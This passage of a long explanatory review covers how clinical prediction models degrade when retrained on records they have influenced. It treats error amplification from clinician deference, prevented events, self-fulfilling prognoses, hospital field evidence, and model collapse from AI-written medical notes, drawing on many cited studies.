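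With the original labels, retraining the model every year worked much better than keeping one trained only on data from 1996 and 1997. When the team changed the labels, the model that was never updated did better than the retrained one. Under these assumptions, a hospital loses accuracy if it doesn't update its model, but it loses even more if it does.

The simulated clinicians followed the model's false alarms between 50% and 100% of the time. The false-positive rate is the share of patients who would survive but for whom the model predicts death. It grew uncontrollably as the updates continued when clinicians trusted the model completely, and much more slowly when they trusted it less. The clinicians' own rate of false alarms had little effect.

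The team also simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its false-positive rate rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The simulated clinicians judged the model by its performance on the original, clean records. The random forest's threshold rose with each update, so it produced fewer false alarms on those records and the clinicians trusted it more, even though it was getting worse on new patients. Real clinicians would find it even harder to adjust their trust, because they would usually see only the contaminated records.

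AUC, the most common measure of accuracy, can miss the problem entirely. In one experiment, the team updated a simple model 50 times, and its AUC stayed roughly level while its false-positive rate kept rising. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and error amplification can raise everyone's estimated risk without changing the order. In the invented hospital, higher levels always rank above lower ones, so the AUC measured against the true outcomes is 0.71 in all three years, while the false-positive rate rises from 12.5% to 66.7%.

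Resetting the threshold does not solve this. In the simulations, the team chose a new threshold after every update to keep the false-positive rate at 20%. But like a real hospital, they had to calculate that rate from records in which many false alarms now counted as correct predictions, so the true rate was much higher than the 20% they calculated.

Adam and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. In the invented hospital, this share is 44% in the clean records, 53% in the model's first year of use and 94% in its third. The first increase is especially suspicious because nobody had changed the model yet.

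### Which thresholds, models and schedules slow the damage

The 2022 study looked for choices developers could make before deploying a model. Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances the share of deaths the model catches against the share of its alarms that are correct. On the Boston data, this threshold had a false-positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues compared it with a stricter threshold that had a somewhat lower F1 score at first and a false-positive rate of 9%. From about 2002, the model with the stricter threshold was more accurate on average.

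No single false-positive rate is safe for every task. If only 1% of patients have the condition, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 99 false alarms in 10,000 patients, alongside 100 real cases. If all the false alarms were recorded as positive labels, nearly half of the recorded cases would be wrong.

A stricter threshold also helps less than having people correct some of the errors. The team compared a model with a false-positive rate of 20% and a *p* of 0.5 with one that had a rate of 10% and a *p* of 1. At the first update, about the same number of labels were wrong in both cases, but the second model deteriorated considerably more. With a *p* of 0.5, clinicians correct a random half of the false positives, including some the model was very sure about, and those corrected cases remain in the data as evidence against the model's errors. A stricter threshold removes only the borderline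 false positives, and with a *p* of 1, the data appear to confirm all the others.

Error amplification harmed complex models more than simple ones. Without it, a neural network with four hidden layers eventually outperformed logistic regression, one of the simplest standard methods. When errors were amplified from an initial false-positive rate of 20%, the network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it was flexible enough to learn the false labels. This difference largely disappeared at an initial rate of 10%. Standard techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely also slowed the deterioration substantially.

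How often developers should update the model depends on whether they keep the old data, which is partly out of date but is the only data the model has not influenced. When they kept all of it, update frequency made no significant difference, but frequent updates did much more harm when they trained only on a window of recent data. The 2020 study had found the same weakness in models refitted on the past year alone. Earlier researchers had recommended that method because it adapted fastest when the Boston hospital changed its record system in 2008.

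Cleaning the records afterwards proved difficult. On a credit-risk dataset, two methods that estimate how much each record helps or harms the model were no better than chance at finding the false labels. In both studies, the most effective remedy was to exclude from each update every patient whose death the model had predicted. This removes the false labels but also many of the real deaths, which are already scarce.

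Testing the model before deployment would not reveal the problem. In a *silent trial*, the hospital runs the model on current patients without showing anyone its predictions, so the predictions cannot affect care or the records. The trial measures the first version's accuracy fairly but provides no evidence about how later versions will behave.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Correct predictions can also corrupt labels. Suppose a model warns that a patient with an infection will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors prevent it by giving fluids in time. The record now shows a patient with all the signs of danger but no event, just as it would after a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success. Adam and colleagues exclude these cases from error amplification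 because they involve no error and need different remedies.

Error amplification biases a model's risk estimates upward and makes the model appear more accurate than it is, while prevented events bias the estimates downward and make it appear less accurate. Both can happen in the same hospital, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, since they usually affect different patients.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain the problem in terms of cause and effect. The first model, ρ₀, learns from patients whose doctors had no model, so it estimates

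E[*Y* | *X*]

This is the average risk of the outcome *Y* for patients with characteristics *X*. Its replacement learns from patients whose doctors had seen the first model's score, so it estimates

E[*Y* | *X*, do(ρ₀)]

The term do(ρ₀) means that someone calculated the first score and showed it to the doctors. The second estimate may be perfectly accurate for patients whose doctors saw that score. But when the hospital installs the new model, doctors stop seeing the old score, so the estimate describes conditions that no longer exist.

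For example, a model may learn that a drug increases the risk of emergency admission. Doctors then take their patients off the drug, and fewer are admitted. A new model, trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, will underestimate the drug's danger. If doctors trust the new model, they may start prescribing the drug again.

Liley and colleagues also worked out what happens if a hospital repeatedly replaces the model, each time using only the latest data. A higher score prompts more care, which lowers the recorded risk and therefore the next score. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk without any model, and each percentage point in the score prompts enough extra care to reduce the real risk by half a point. The first score is 50%, which reduces the recorded risk to 25%. The second score is therefore 25%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 37.5%.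 The scores keep swinging by smaller amounts and settle at about 33%. At that point the model correctly predicts the risk of patients whose doctors have seen a score of 33%, but this is neither the risk without treatment nor the risk with the best available care.

If doctors respond more strongly, the scores never settle. When each point in the score reduces the risk by a full point, the first score of 50% reduces the recorded risk to zero. The next model scores these patients at zero, doctors stop intervening, and the risk goes back to 50%. Patients in one period then receive intensive care and those in the next receive none, although their underlying condition is the same. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the population and the doctors' responses stay the same. A hospital that kept its old data would see smaller swings.

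### How much accuracy prevented events could cost

The largest simulation of prevented events used 130,000 critical-care admissions from two American health systems. In the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining (HealthDay, 2023). Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged. The researchers always set the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths.

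*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier, more detailed version. The team assumed that doctors would act on some share of the correct warnings and save the patient. Even when this share was only 5%, one retraining on the Boston data reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Out of 1,000 survivors, the model would have wrongly flagged 730 instead of 560. The average drop in specificity over all the retrainings was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.48, and the losses levelled off after two or three rounds.

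The damage is surprisingly large given that only one flagged patient in 20 is saved. A second assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also supposed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would die of neglect because staff were paying attention to others. This adds deaths among patients who look healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more healthy-looking people. The team says that retraining harms the model even with little or no neglect.

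Using one model can also harm other models that nobody has used yet. The team simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing the injury sometimes prevents the death too, which changes the hospital's death records. A new model trained on those records to predict death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, and its developers might not even know that the kidney model exists.

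Vaid and colleagues tried marking for the new model which patients' doctors had acted on a prediction, and they also tried leaving those patients out. Neither remedy fully restored the lost accuracy. The team also argues that diagnostic models are immune to this kind of corruption because treatment cannot change a diagnosis that has already been made. This holds for the disease itself, but a model can still corrupt the diagnostic label if the doctor who writes it has deferred to the model.

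Prevented events also make it hard to tell whether a model needs retraining. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated doctors who increasingly acted on the warnings of an unchanged model. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply as their interventions became more frequent and more effective. A hospital that relied on those figures alone might retrain or abandon a model whose accuracy appeared to fall because doctors were using its warnings to save lives.

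Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the model has prevented and correcting the figures to account for them. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the truth. A hospital using this method needs a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works, and that estimate will be wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes an alternative that looks for changes in how well predicted risks match actual ones. But according to Ansari and colleagues, procedures of this kind become less effective as clinicians trust the model more, which is when the bias is greatest.

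### Predictions that make themselves true

When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may reserve it for the patients who are likely to do well, so a bad prognosis can lead to less care. A prediction of death can then come true because doctors withheld the treatment, even if the model made no mistake to begin with.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital used to treat everyone but now wants to spare patients who will not live long enough to justify the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who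 would have benefited most.

A hypothetical example shows why the usual checks miss the harm. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When everyone is treated, the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, and the AUC rises to about 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would conclude that the policy was a success.

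AUC can also rise because some patients are doing better. If nobody had received radiotherapy before, and the model led doctors to treat a group with a good prognosis who benefited from it, the gap in outcomes between that group and the others would widen. To interpret a rise, the hospital has to know whom it treated before it adopted the model and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derived these results for a simple case with two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely fit that description, but in the team's numerical experiments, some harmful models had a good AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme.

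Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, is more informative. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. A model that helps patients also becomes miscalibrated, because fewer of them die than it predicted. The team proved that, in this setting, a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration both before and after deployment is therefore a sign that the model was useless for deciding on treatment.

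Retraining would remove even this warning sign. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, which would be correct as long as they received no treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor deployed models mainly by predictive performance, a measure that cannot distinguish this situation from a successful one.

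Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate such retraining with a hypothetical patient who develops severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The only remaining option is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates that patients like this have a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to those with at least 10%. From 2020 to 2025, such patients therefore do not receive ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then estimates their chance of survival at 0%.

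The original 9% may have been accurate, but it was a mistake to treat a low chance of survival as proof that ECMO would do little good, when it might have saved nine of every 100 such patients. ECMO may also improve, but if survival with a newer machine rose to 30%, the hospital's records would not show it. Froomkin and colleagues predicted the same lack of evidence about cancer treatments that an AI system never recommends.

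### Evidence from working hospitals

There is much less evidence about models in daily use. The closest thing to a field test comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which in October 2020 introduced CHARTwatch, a system that predicts which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues examined 100 consecutive alerts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). They surveyed the clinicians and read the patients' charts to estimate how often an alert had prevented a deterioration. Clinicians said they had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

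The team then used these observations to simulate retraining. In the scenario that best matched CHARTwatch, about 10% of correct alerts saved the patient. They estimated that each retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up. If five retrainings each lowered the AUC by the full 2%, it would fall by about a tenth.

This effect is far milder than in the intensive-care simulations by Adam and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the CHARTwatch study. The main reason is that the simulations' assumptions corrupt many more labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die or deteriorate. With a false-positive rate of 20% and complete trust in the model, the intensive-care simulation records 180 survivors as deaths in the first round, more than the number of real deaths. With CHARTwatch, if the model catches 70 of the 100 patients and one in ten of those alerts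 prevents the event, seven events disappear from the records.

The two systems also prompt different actions. A CHARTwatch alert leads clinicians to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment, so a false alarm will seldom cause the event it predicted. The intensive-care model causes harm when its predictions lead doctors to stop treatment. Adam and colleagues describe their 2020 simulation as a worst case, and Vaid and colleagues call the combination of neglect and rigid obedience unrealistic. The worst case is still useful for studying systems that ration care or act without a doctor, but it is a poor guide to a ward alarm that doctors disagree with a third of the time.

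These differences do not explain why the models in Vaid and colleagues' simulation also lost more accuracy than CHARTwatch, even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient. The assumption about neglect may be part of the reason, as may differences in the patients and the amount of data. CHARTwatch's result is also an AUC, and specificity generally fell much more than AUC in Vaid and colleagues' simulations, so a small change in AUC could accompany a noticeable increase in false alarms.

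The Toronto study has further limits. A hundred alerts from one hospital are too few to establish a precise rate, and it is hard to judge from a chart whether a patient would have deteriorated without the alert. The retraining was only simulated. The study also examined only prevented events, so it does not estimate error amplification.

Other deployed systems may prevent more events than CHARTwatch did. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected a commercial risk score directly to its rapid response teams, which treat patients whose condition is worsening. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that mortality fell by 18%. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as an association, so other changes at the hospitals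 may account for some of the drop. If the alerts caused the drop, almost a fifth of the expected deaths are missing from the new records. A model retrained on those records would learn to rate the patients most in need of a response team as fairly safe.

*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that two-thirds of the studies carried out after a model went into use did not report the model's accuracy in practice. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines in accuracy. Those declines could mean that the models were failing, or that doctors were acting on the warnings and preventing sepsis.

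Some hospitals may be able to postpone retraining. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them, without retraining, on records from later years, up to 2021. AUC did not change significantly, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, although calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the models, and the test covered only three or four years. In the Boston simulations, which ran for two decades, never updating the models hurt performance much more.

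Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite an analysis of the property website Zillow, whose published estimates of house prices appear to have influenced the prices themselves. An estimate that was too high tended to push up the sale price, which then became data for later estimates. This only required buyers and sellers to give the estimates some weight, not to defer to them completely.

For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues suggest excluding from the retraining data every patient who triggered an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. But some of these alerts were false alarms, and the records of those patients would teach the model to raise fewer. To keep those records and discard only the ones where the alert may have changed the outcome, a hospital has to log which alerts its clinicians acted on, or maintain a holdout of patients whose care the model does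 not influence.

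## Retraining on records that AI has written

In the hospitals described so far, an AI system altered some of the labels, but people still wrote the records. Generative AI, which produces text and images, can now write the records too. An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and other systems draft radiology reports and discharge summaries. If developers train new models on these documents, the models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. If this happens often enough, it can lead to *model collapse*, in which generative models lose variety and accuracy, starting with rare cases.

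### A bell curve fitted to its own output

The simplest example of collapse doesn't involve a neural network. A computer fits a bell curve to the blood pressures of 100 patients by calculating their mean and their variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It then draws 100 new values from that curve, fits a second curve only to those values, and repeats the process.

The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the observed values most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because the mean of a sample is closer to the sampled values, on the whole, than the true mean is. With *n* samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by

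(*n* − 1)/*n*

For 100 samples this factor is 0.99. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of what it was.

A fall in variance affects rare values far more than common ones. On the original curve, 32% of values are more than one standard deviation from the centre, and one in 370 is more than three. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre doesn't move, about 10% of values still lie beyond the first of these distances, but only one in 1.4 million lies beyond the second.

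Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero, because the random errors multiply from round to round. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, it ends at 75% of its original value, although the two changes average zero. With 100 samples per round, a typical run keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

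A rare diagnosis can disappear in a single round of retraining. Suppose that one of 1,000 records mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned all the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new records. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, and a model trained only on those records cannot learn that it exists. A formula derived by Suresh and colleagues gives a disease with one record about a 16% chance of surviving ten such rounds, and a disease with ten records about an 82% chance. The time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original data.

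Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model begins to lose rare cases, from late collapse, when its output has become narrow and hardly resembles the original data. They proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to samples from the previous fit, its variance falls to zero, even with an unbiased estimate of the variance, and its mean drifts further and further from the true value. Real models also err because they may be unable to represent the true distribution and because their training is imperfect.

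The team also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. The model wrote a continuation for every passage, the next model was trained on those continuations, and the process was repeated. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers included a random 10% of the original articles in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

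### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the bell-curve example, each round discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that AI-written text on the internet joins the older human text instead of replacing it. They trained sequences of small language models, starting from simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the "real" data came from outside the sequence but not from humans. The error on these original stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

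Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the result. The team therefore ran a version in which the synthetic dataset grew just as fast but contained none of the earlier data. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that the error stays bounded for a simple linear model. Each synthetic dataset adds some random error of its own. Under replacement these errors add up, so the hundredth model has 100 times the squared error of the first. Under accumulation, the *i*th dataset makes up only 1/*i* of the training data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The total can never exceed

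1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error. With a growing but wholly synthetic dataset, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 5.2 after 100 generations and keep growing without limit.

Rare cases can disappear even when the average error stays bounded. The team repeated the experiment with models that generate pictures of faces. Even when the data accumulated, the error still rose, though slowly, and the pictures became less varied. Later models still generated both men and women, but the faces no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories.

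### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser's team disagreed because the error had stopped increasing.

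The same difference explains much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which found that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. In that paper, collapse means that beyond some point, larger training sets no longer improve the model, which can happen even when the error stays bounded.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts rest on experiments with unrealistic assumptions, chiefly that developers delete their old data. They expect no catastrophic decline in large models trained on the web, but they do expect some rare cases to be lost, and say it is unclear how many and how fast. Their judgment is not neutral, since two of the four had also worked on the accumulation study. For medicine, the expected loss of rare cases matters more than the reassurance about average performance.

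Later theoretical results are mixed. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs families of distributions for which a model fitted to real data is excellent, but a single round of refitting on that data plus an equal amount of the model's own output can ruin it. These families are artificial, built to show that keeping the real data while adding model output is not enough to prevent collapse without further assumptions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

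The most encouraging result comes from Turgeman and Tirer (2026). *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* studies a bell curve fitted to batches of data that mix real and synthetic values nobody can tell apart. If developers keep all the earlier data, the expected variance never falls by more than a fraction 2/*n* of its original value, where *n* is the number of original real samples. With 100 samples, it stays at 98% or more, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. If a fixed share of each new batch is real, however small, the fitted curve converges on the true one.

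Convergence may take a very long time, though. It is as fast as with purely real data if less than half of each batch is synthetic, but slows as the synthetic share rises beyond that. If 90% is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean takes roughly 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. A hospital that retrains its models every year or two will never get close to convergence.

For large language models, the effect of training on synthetic text depends on the type of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which studied a single round of training, found that AI-rephrased versions of existing text often helped when mixed with natural text. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often made performance worse, with patterns like those of model collapse.

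Most of this research is compatible with the conclusion that training each model only on its predecessor's output is harmful, and that keeping real data limits the harm. Researchers don't yet know how much real data it takes to preserve rare cases.

### Four generations of synthetic medical records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested model collapse on medical data. For each task, they trained a first model on real records and used it to generate a synthetic dataset. They then trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the synthetic data alone, and repeated this until they had four generations trained only on synthetic output. Because each generation started from the same pretrained model, any decline had to come from the data.

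| Task | Model | Real data at the start | Change by the fourth synthetic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing radiology reports | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 216,307 reports | Vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 |
| Writing general clinical notes | GPT-2 | 790 notes | Distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222 |
| Writing glaucoma notes | Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 1,000 notes | Diagnostic terms fell by 78.5% |
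| Reporting on real chest X-rays | R2GenGPT, built on Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 9,781 images with reports | Share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9% |
| Generating chest X-rays | A diffusion model | 5,534 images | Share of male patients rose from 53% to 70% |

In the sampled radiology reports from the last generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. Vocabulary size, a simple measure of variety, can mislead. In the glaucoma notes it more than tripled, but most of the extra words were irrelevant to medicine, and the terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became rare.

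The most worrying results came from the model that reported on real X-rays. The rate at which it reported "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3% by the fourth synthetic generation. Its average detection rate for five important findings fell from 80% to 8%. Every generation received the same real images, but these alone did not keep the reports accurate.

Some of the paper's numbers contradict one another. The share of images that the first model called normal is 40.1% in the text and 60% in a figure caption. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of images in which the model reported pneumothorax rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, although by the end it also called about 95% of images normal. The second analysis may have counted reports that said "no pneumothorax". The paper also gives the fall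 in its overall safety score as both 55% and 70%, and the printed scores, 0.843 and 0.381, match 55%. The loss of variety appears in too many separate tests to be a counting error, but the exact rates, including the 40.3%, need replication.

Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries, covering 25 patients and four generations of models, until each was fit for use. They did not know which model had written which summary. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, so the starting model was already poor. They changed 65.4% of the text from the next model, the first to learn from synthetic summaries, and an average of 87.6% from the last two.

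He and colleagues conclude that informal human review will not keep bad text out of the records, because the text stays fluent and busy doctors will let it through. Their experiment doesn't show this, though it may be true. The physicians in the experiment were asked to correct everything, and they rewrote nearly all of the worst summaries. The researchers also didn't train any model on the corrected versions, so the study provides no evidence about how well ordinary editing would slow the decline.

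### Why the records collapsed so quickly

The bell curve took 100 rounds to lose most of its variance with only 100 samples, but the radiology model lost nearly all of its vocabulary in four rounds even though it had more than 200,000 reports. Chance omissions from a sample that large cannot explain such a rapid loss.

The way the models generated text probably explains much of this. At each step, GPT-2 chose only among the 50 likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words), and a further setting made the likelier ones even more probable. The X-ray model used beam search, which looks for a highly probable report instead of drawing one at random. Developers often use such settings to make text more fluent, but the settings also remove unusual wording in every round, however large the dataset is. Gerstgrasser's team also found that error grew faster when their models favoured likely words more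 strongly. The study by He and colleagues did not separate this effect from the others.

The main experiments were also severe in giving later generations no real reports, the purest form of the replacement condition. The radiology text model wrote its reports from only an opening word, with no information about a patient. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and one of them, GPT-2, dates from 2019, so the speed of the decline is a poor guide to what would happen with current systems.

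### Three remedies

He and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-2 with 5,000 radiology reports per generation: mixing in real reports, producing more synthetic ones, and selecting both kinds more carefully. The table gives each model's *perplexity* on real reports in the fourth generation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model does about as well as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens at each step. The first model, trained on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

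| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with selection | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

The first quarter of real data made by far the largest difference to perplexity, as the theory of accumulation predicts. But perplexity is an average, and the model's own reports still had a small vocabulary. With 25% real data they contained only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 with no real data. He's team recommends that at least 50% to 75% of the data be real.

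Producing more synthetic text did not help. Perplexity was higher than with the smaller dataset, but the scores varied so widely that the difference may mean little. Extra samples make accidental omissions less likely, but they do not correct a model's systematic tendency to leave out rare words.

For the third remedy, the researchers kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured real reports that were unusual. With 25% real data, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 but hardly changed the perplexity. For generated X-rays, it improved image quality by 40%, almost to the level reached with 50% real data. The method reduces the number of real records needed, but it still requires some to compare with the synthetic ones.

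None of these experiments tested the favourable case that Gerstgrasser's team had studied, in which all real and synthetic data are kept. Each generation received real reports, but the synthetic ones from earlier generations were discarded.

### Collapse and deference

Model collapse and a profession's deference to AI both involve a feedback loop, but they damage different things. Model collapse is a loss of variety from repeated sampling, and it can happen even if the first model learned the data perfectly. Deference corrupts the answers recorded for each case, even when every patient is real.

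Suppose that radiologists always adopt the answers of a system that misses tumours behind the heart. Scans from new patients are as varied as ever, and some show tumours behind the heart, but the labels omit those tumours. A developer who checked the dataset for signs of collapse, such as repetitive images or a shrinking range of patients, would find none.

When experts defer to a more accurate AI, their labels improve on average. But if each new model is trained on records sampled from the previous one, rare cases gradually disappear, however good the first model was.

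Keeping old data helps with both problems, but the proofs about accumulation are less reassuring for labels because they assume that the original data is sound and that new real data comes from the true distribution. A new scan with a copied label meets the second condition for the image but not for the label. If the original radiologists had the same blind spot as the system, keeping their labels preserves the error.

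The two processes combine when an AI system drafts a report about a real patient and a doctor signs it without adding what the draft left out. An extreme version is the X-ray experiment by He, which is equivalent to radiologists approving every draft unread for four generations of models. The images were real, but the previous model wrote all the text, so the reports lost variety and the labels became wrong at the same time.

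An invented example shows how much the results of retraining depend on doctors correcting the AI's reports. A system trained on complete records mentions a rare finding for 80% of the patients who have it. Radiologists add the finding to some of the reports that omit it. The hospital then trains each new model only on the signed reports, and each model mentions the finding 80% as often as its training reports did.

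| Share of omissions that radiologists correct | Cases recorded after one round | After four rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| One in ten | 82% | 53% | 36% |
| Half | 90% | 84% | 83% |

The radiologists' corrections act here like fresh real data in the theory of model collapse. Even a few corrections keep the finding from vanishing, but many are needed to keep it near its true frequency. Error amplification, in which a model's mistakes become the next model's labels, occurs here through omissions in the text.

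AI can also drop specialist detail when it rewrites a genuine note. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), language models rephrased clinical notes once, and the new versions tended to use more general terms and leave out concepts such as medical devices and spaces or junctions in the body. This loss occurred without retraining, so it would add to any loss that retraining caused.

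AI-written errors can also spread through a patient's record without retraining. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added a possible diagnosis, found nowhere else in the record, to notes from 300 hospital stays and had other language models summarise each stay. Their main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The model almost always described the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed, and standard quality scores did not detect the change.

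A clinician who reviewed 24 of these cases thought only 14 of the additions were unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. Such hedges could also end up in training labels, as they did when a program labelled the Stanford X-rays from their reports.

AI text without deliberate errors had a weaker effect. Another model rated the accuracy of hospital summaries produced from the records on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings were 0.47 points lower when AI-written summaries of earlier notes made up half of the record than when the same amount of copied human text had been added. Liu and colleagues call this modest, since it is about half the variation between repeated runs. Ratings did not drop in this way when an AI rephrased the copied human notes but kept their content,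 so the problem came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

### How much of the record AI writes

AI scribes have spread quickly, but the share of doctors who use them is much larger than the share of notes the scribes draft. *Take note* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that 70% of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco, health system use them. In a study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 21% had adopted a scribe (HealthDay, *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time*, 2026), and only 32% of those adopters used it for more than half of their visits (Mass General Brigham, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*). If all the clinicians saw similar numbers of patients, scribes drafted at most about 14% of their notes.

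Two health systems have counted how many of their notes contain text from an AI scribe. At Vanderbilt, more than 2,400 clinicians gained access to a scribe on 15 January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included its text, according to Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports a share of 8.6% among 315,242 notes from a network of emergency departments between May 2024 and June 2025, although its counts do not fully reconcile. Both figures are more than a year old, and the share has probably grown since.

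Clinicians seem to keep most of what an AI scribe writes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used one for 248 notes. They deleted about 5% of its 44,589 words and added 18,140 of their own, so AI-written words made up 70% to 78% of the final text, depending on which of the study's totals is used. In a survey by Harvey (2026), clinicians said that 84% of AI-drafted notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the content. Light editing may mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them closely. Few researchers have compared real drafts with the notes clinicians finally signed, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*

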